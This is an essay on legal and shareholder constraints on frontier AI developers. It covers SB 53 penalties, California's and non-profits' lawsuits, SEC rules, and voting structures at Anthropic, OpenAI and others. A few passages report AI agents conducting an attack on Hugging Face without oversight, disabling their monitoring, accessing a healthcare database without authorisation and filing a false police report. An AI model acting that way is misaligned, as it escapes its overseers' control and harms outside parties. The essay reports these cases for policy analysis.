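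A large enough penalty for breaking a safety promise can help customers and regulators tell careful developers from reckless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that promising to delay dangerous models brings a developer $10 million of extra business. A careful developer has a 1% chance of breaking the promise, and a reckless one has a 50% chance. If the penalty is $100 million, the expected penalty is $1 million for the careful developer and $50 million for the reckless one, so only the careful developer gains by promising. If the penalty is $1 million, the expected penalties fall to $10,000 and $500,000, so both developers gain by promising, and customers and regulators can't use the promise to tell them apart.

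The argument for a larger penalty weakens if honest companies can break the rules by accident. If vague wording gives the careful developer a 15% chance of losing a dispute over what it promised, a $100 million penalty has an expected cost of $15 million, and that developer stays silent too. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests such disagreements will be common.

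The $1 million fine seems too small either to deter developers from publishing commitments or to make them keep those commitments. A developer can also lawfully avoid the fine by changing its framework before violating it. The law then requires only that the developer publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### Lawsuits over safety claims

Consumer-protection law may make a false safety claim far more expensive. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, after issuing a subpoena in October. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws at the top; both are much older than SB 53. According to the complaint, hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging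 Face. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight, and the state calls its promises deceptive.

Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it operates and give up profits from the practices at issue, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The state has yet to prove its claims, and OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

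California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts may count every misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under that law and a related false advertising law for deceptively marketing pelvic mesh implants. A court could also order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which SB 53's fines cannot require. Such an order would meet the standard for a meaningful constraint if it delayed or restricted the company's work.

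Four non-profits filed a similar suit in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Only the attorney general can collect SB 53's fines, so the non-profits are also suing under the unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other incidents in which models acted without human control, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI, mostly over harm to children and dangerous advice from ChatGPT.

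The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC can already act against deceptive practices, so it does not need an AI law to punish a false claim about safety. It had announced no charges by early December. Axios reported that Anthropic has said the inquiry could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models.

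These cases also give developers a reason to disclose less. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own report about agents disabling their monitoring, and a later paper in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at a rival developer might conclude that publishing such findings is unwise. SB 53 counters this a little by requiring some disclosure, but not research papers like the one Bonta cited.

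### Secrecy, burden and the threat from Washington

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both industry groups, opposed SB 53, and three others opposed it unless it was amended. Anthropic supported it. Critics say such laws expose trade secrets, help attackers and burden companies with paperwork, and the final text largely addresses these objections. Developers may redact anything necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe what they removed and keep the original for five years. This addresses the concern about attackers fairly well, but it also lets a company decide, at least at first, what counts as a trade secret, so it could withhold details that are merely embarrassing.

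The objection that these laws are burdensome is weak for companies with billions in revenue that already published most of the material. It would be stronger if each state wrote different rules, but so far the states have largely copied one another. Even *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

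Coverage is uneven abroad. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Developers could therefore move dangerous work to countries that don't require them to report it.

The federal government has opposed state laws on frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal those laws, but Congress could override them. It does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

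California may go further than SB 53. According to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026), state lawmakers want to station independent safety auditors inside the leading developers, which would supply some of the inspection that SB 53 lacks. Another bill, SB 27, would limit how much computing power developers could devote to AI research and make them wait before using new models for it (Mowshowitz, *RTFB*, 2026). Legislators introduced it on 7 December, so its chances are unclear. If it passed, developers could have to slow down however good their published frameworks were.

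## Shareholder votes at companies their founders control

Investors who learn that a company is dangerous can keep their shares and vote for change, as Berk and van Binsbergen recommend. In 2021, a tiny investor used shareholder votes to put three directors on ExxonMobil's board. It could not have done so at Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX or Anthropic, where founders can outvote all other shareholders.

### Why a vote can do more than a sale

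Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) use a mathematical model in *Exit versus Voice* to compare selling shares with voting them at companies that harm outsiders. In the model, voting leads to the best outcome for society if most investors care even slightly about other people. Selling leads to that outcome only if all investors care a good deal. If most investors are purely selfish, selling works better than voting, though neither generally reaches the best outcome.

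Selling is weak because a lower share price attracts buyers who don't care about the harm. As Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2020) explain in *Exit vs. Voice*, a summary of an earlier draft, if 10% of investors sell, fewer than 10% of companies clean up. A vote has no such leak. The model assumes that each shareholder votes as if that one vote decided the matter, so a shareholder supports the safer option if

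λ × (B − C) > s × C

Here B is the harm that the safer option avoids, C is what that option costs the company, s is the fraction of the company the shareholder owns, and λ is the weight the shareholder gives to other people's welfare.

Suppose that three months of extra testing would cost a developer $3 billion and reduce the chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected benefit is $20 billion, so the net benefit is $17 billion. An investor who owns a ten-millionth of the company would lose $300. If that investor values a dollar of other people's welfare at a tenth of a cent, the net benefit is still worth $17 million to them, so they vote for the testing. A founder with the same values who owns 1.3% of the company would lose about $40 million and votes against it. Small, diversified shareholders are therefore better voters on such questions than founders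 or managers paid in shares, which is roughly the opposite of what company law assumes.

The result holds only if voters know B, and for AI nobody does. Broccardo and colleagues suggest that specialised funds could study the issues and vote for their clients, but a fund can't look up the chance of a catastrophe either. The model also treats the vote as binding, whereas most shareholder proposals in the United States are advisory, and a board may ignore them even if a majority supports them. Elections of directors do bind the company. Broccardo and colleagues accept that voting is futile where one person holds most of the votes, and give Mark Zuckerberg's control of Facebook as an example.

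### Three seats at ExxonMobil

Engine No. 1, a new hedge fund, owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, a stake worth roughly $40 million, when it began its campaign in December 2020. It nominated four directors, arguing that the company had earned poor returns and had no credible plan for a world that burned less oil. In May 2021 shareholders elected three of them to the 12-member board. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index-fund managers, each supported at least some of the nominees.

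The company's spending changed less than its board. In December 2021 ExxonMobil promised $15 billion over six years for projects to lower emissions. It later raised its plans to as much as $30 billion by 2030, then in December 2025 cut them to about $20 billion. In 2023 it agreed to buy Pioneer, a shale oil producer, for about $60 billion, and it planned to pump more oil and gas. It had cut its spending plans for oil and gas during the pandemic, before Engine No. 1's campaign began, so the campaign didn't cause those cuts.

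Engine No. 1 won partly because it appealed to profit, so large funds could support it without asking their clients to give anything up. But when oil prices rose in 2022, the profit argument favoured drilling. A campaign to make an AI developer delay a profitable model would have to persuade funds to accept a loss, at least on that company's shares.

### What shareholders have asked AI companies for

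Since late 2023, shareholders have put a series of AI proposals to the large technology companies.

| Company and meeting | Request | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on AI and misinformation | About 21% |
| Meta, 2024 | Annual report on the risks of generative AI, including misinformation | 17% of all votes, 56.3% of independent votes |
| Alphabet, 2024 | Similar report | 45.7% of independent votes |
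| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on how it obtains data to train AI | About 36% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Three AI-related proposals | 11.5%, 28.6% and 37.6%, without the founders' special shares |

The 2024 figures for independent shareholders come from Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) and exclude the founders' special shares and a small group of insiders. The Meta proposal would also have required the company to explain how it would remedy harms and measure its success, according to ESG Investor. The two Meta figures together imply that independent shareholders cast only about 30% of the votes, so their majority could not come close to passing the proposal.

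The conservative non-profit NLPC (2025) asked Alphabet to report on the privacy of the data it uses for AI, and put a similar proposal to Meta. Proposals on AI data use won 12.37% of the vote at Alphabet (PRI, *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*) and 9.93% at Meta (PRI, *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*).

In 2026, shareholders asked Amazon, Alphabet and Meta how they would keep their climate promises while AI used much more energy. All three boards recommended voting against the request, saying they already disclosed enough (Insurance Journal). Alphabet's board gave a similar answer on misinformation in 2024, citing its existing risk frameworks and public reports (Fortune, 2024).

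It is hard to trace any change in conduct to these votes. Microsoft published its first report on responsible AI in May 2024, five months after its vote, but it had already promised one in July 2023. The proposals were mainly requests for information about misinformation, data and energy. Even if all of them had passed, no company would have had to delay a model or restrict a training run.

AI proposals have also failed at companies that give every share one vote. Microsoft's were voted down, and one at IBM received just 2.4% of the vote in 2026, according to Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026). Alphabet's three proposals in the table would have failed even without the founders' special shares. Most investors seem unconvinced by these particular requests.

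Outside shareholders want equal votes. At Alphabet, a proposal to give every share one vote won 31%. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that it would have won about 96% without the ten-vote shares. A similar proposal at Meta won about 26% (Barchart (2026)). Founders who hold a majority of the votes can defeat any proposal to equalize them.

### Fewer proposals reach a vote

An SEC rule requires a listed company to put a shareholder's proposal on the ballot unless the proposal falls under one of several exceptions. Companies that wanted to leave a proposal out usually asked the SEC's staff to agree first. In February 2025 the staff made it easier to exclude proposals on social issues that were not significant to the company. In November 2025 they said they would stop ruling on most requests for the 2026 season. A company could then exclude a proposal on its own judgement, and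 a shareholder who disagreed might have to sue.

Shareholders submitted about 789 proposals for 2026, down from 951 a year earlier (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *The 2026 Proxy Season*, 2026). In the season to June 2026, 334 proposals reached a vote, down from 627 two seasons before (McCarthy, Sasso and colleagues, *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals*, 2026). The decline began before the staff withdrew, so the new policy can explain only part of it.

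The difference between 2025 and 2026 is clearest at Amazon. In 2025 the company asked to exclude twelve proposals. The SEC's staff agreed on five, shareholders withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 none of the seven proposals it wanted to exclude went to a vote, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

State law may further limit which proposals reach a vote. Texas lets listed companies based there refuse most proposals from shareholders who own less than $1 million of shares and less than 3% of the company. ExxonMobil's shareholders approved moving its legal home in 2026, when nearly all such proposals passed (Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2026)). Engine No. 1's $40 million stake would have met the Texas threshold, but the stakes of many small campaigners would not.

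### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's structure as "novel", which is fair. It has five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, with a single share |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
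| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | No vote, except where the law requires one |

The general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the trust elects the other four, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Any four of the seven co-founders decide how to cast the Class F vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no four agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Anthropic warned public investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

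Even if all the shareholders other than the founders voted together, they would lose all three seats. At $83 a share, a value of $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares. Amazon holds 14.6% of them, Google 13.4% and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund about 5%, all without votes, which leaves at most about 12 billion Class A shares. The seven founders own roughly 240 million each, or 1.7 billion in all. That is at least 14% of Class A and about 7% of the general vote. The founders therefore have 57% of the vote, and everyone else has at most 43%.

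If the founders were deadlocked, the outsiders could use their large majority of Class A shares to win all three seats. Engine No. 1 won the same number at ExxonMobil, on a larger board. However, the trust's four directors could still outvote the outsiders' three.

Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company, though one seat is vacant. The trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, choose their own successors. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), they have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they influence Anthropic mainly by choosing directors.

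It is less clear how secure the trust is. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Before the listing, the company's charter gave other shareholders no way to override the trust, but the trust's agreement is not public and may give them one (loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Either way, public investors can't remove a trustee who ignores a safety problem.

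Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Under Delaware law, shareholders with at least $2 million of a listed company's shares can sue if directors fail to do this. A large pension fund could easily afford to sue, but this right is a weak constraint because courts defer heavily to directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest.

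### SpaceX and OpenAI

Elon Musk controls SpaceX. Before the company merged with xAI and listed its shares, he held close to four fifths of its votes with less than half of its equity. Founders also hold most of the votes at Meta (60.8%) and Alphabet (52.9%), according to Glass Lewis.

Since OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has had the right to appoint and remove the directors of the company that runs the business. The Foundation started with about 26% of the shares and Microsoft with about 27%, but this right does not depend on the Foundation's shareholding. If OpenAI keeps this structure when it lists, public shareholders will not choose its directors.

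Formal control of a company may not be enough in a crisis, because investors and employees without votes can still withhold the money and labour it needs. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had full legal power to do so, and investors had no vote. Nearly all of the staff then threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days.

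### Should people who own everything want less risk?

Madison Condon, a legal scholar, argued in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020) that large index funds have a financial reason to restrain harmful companies. They own shares in nearly every listed company, so they lose money when one company damages the others. Such a fund might want an oil company to cut emissions even if that lowered its profits.

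The developer's extra testing costs $3 billion and reduces the chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. A fund that owns 5% of every listed company loses $150 million on the developer. If listed companies would bear all the losses from the catastrophe, the fund avoids an expected loss of $1 billion, so it should vote for the testing even if it has no concern for other people. A founder whose only asset is 1.3% of the $1.5 trillion developer loses about $40 million and avoids an expected loss of about $20 million, so a purely selfish founder would release the model without the testing.

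Roberto Tallarita's *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023) challenges this reasoning, mainly for climate change. One of his objections is that much of the damage from a warmer climate will fall on poor countries, households and future generations rather than on the listed companies in a portfolio. If only a tenth of the damage in the AI example fell on listed companies, the fund would avoid an expected loss of $100 million, less than the $150 million it gives up.

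He also points out that a fund manager owes a duty to each of its funds separately. BlackRock, for instance, runs broad index funds and funds that hold only technology companies. A vote for slower AI development might help investors in the broad funds but hurt those in the technology funds. A fund manager also can't do much about companies that are private, foreign or controlled by somebody else, and nearly all frontier developers are at least one of these.

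The manager also has little incentive to campaign. If it charges 0.05% a year, the $850 million net gain in the example raises its annual fees by only $425,000. A serious campaign against a developer could cost more than that and antagonise a company whose pension business the manager wants.

Condon's argument has a further problem when applied to AI. Diversified investors also own the companies that gain from faster AI, including chipmakers, cloud providers and businesses that use the models. Whether these investors should want more speed or more caution depends on how they weigh those gains against the chance of disaster. Caldecott says few investors have written down what they believe about such questions, and he lists "growth first" among the positions an investor might reasonably hold.

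The risk of extinction gives investors a stronger reason to vote than to sell. As the example of the share and the bond showed, the chance that a company might kill everyone gives an investor no financial reason to sell its shares. But an investor who wants to live has a good reason to vote for more testing, because that vote might decide the outcome and costs almost nothing. This reason to vote is the strength of the model from Broccardo and colleagues, but it disappears when founders control the company, because other investors' votes can't decide the outcome.

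### Could founder control make AI safer?

Votes help only if shareholders use them to ask for caution, and shareholders may want the opposite. If a rival releases a better model first, analysts could decide that Anthropic is slow and too safe, as SAN suggests in *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure*. With ordinary voting, shareholders could then replace its directors with people who promised faster releases. Anthropic planned to give its founders extra votes to help insulate them from such pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

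This is a serious argument, and the record of AI proposals gives it some support. Investors have never come close to demanding a pause at a frontier developer, and those who doubted Anthropic's offering mostly worried about its price. The founders could also accept lower profits without risking their jobs, because they keep their majority of votes even if they give away 98% of their shares. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which weakens the personal financial motive in the earlier example. However, someone who wants to fund good causes may still want the shares to be valuable.

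But the founders' votes protect whatever the founders decide, including a decision to develop AI faster. Zuckerberg and Musk have equally secure control, and their companies score worse than Anthropic in the Future of Life Institute's index. Anthropic loosened its safety framework in February, when it had no public shareholders pressing it to do so. Frazier and Tallarita discuss what could make a safety commitment last when it conflicts with profit in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (2026). Founder control alone can't make a commitment last, because founders can change their minds.

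The founders will eventually leave, and the Class F share disappears once the founders' company has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then elect three directors without being outvoted, and the trust would still elect four. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks chosen for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.
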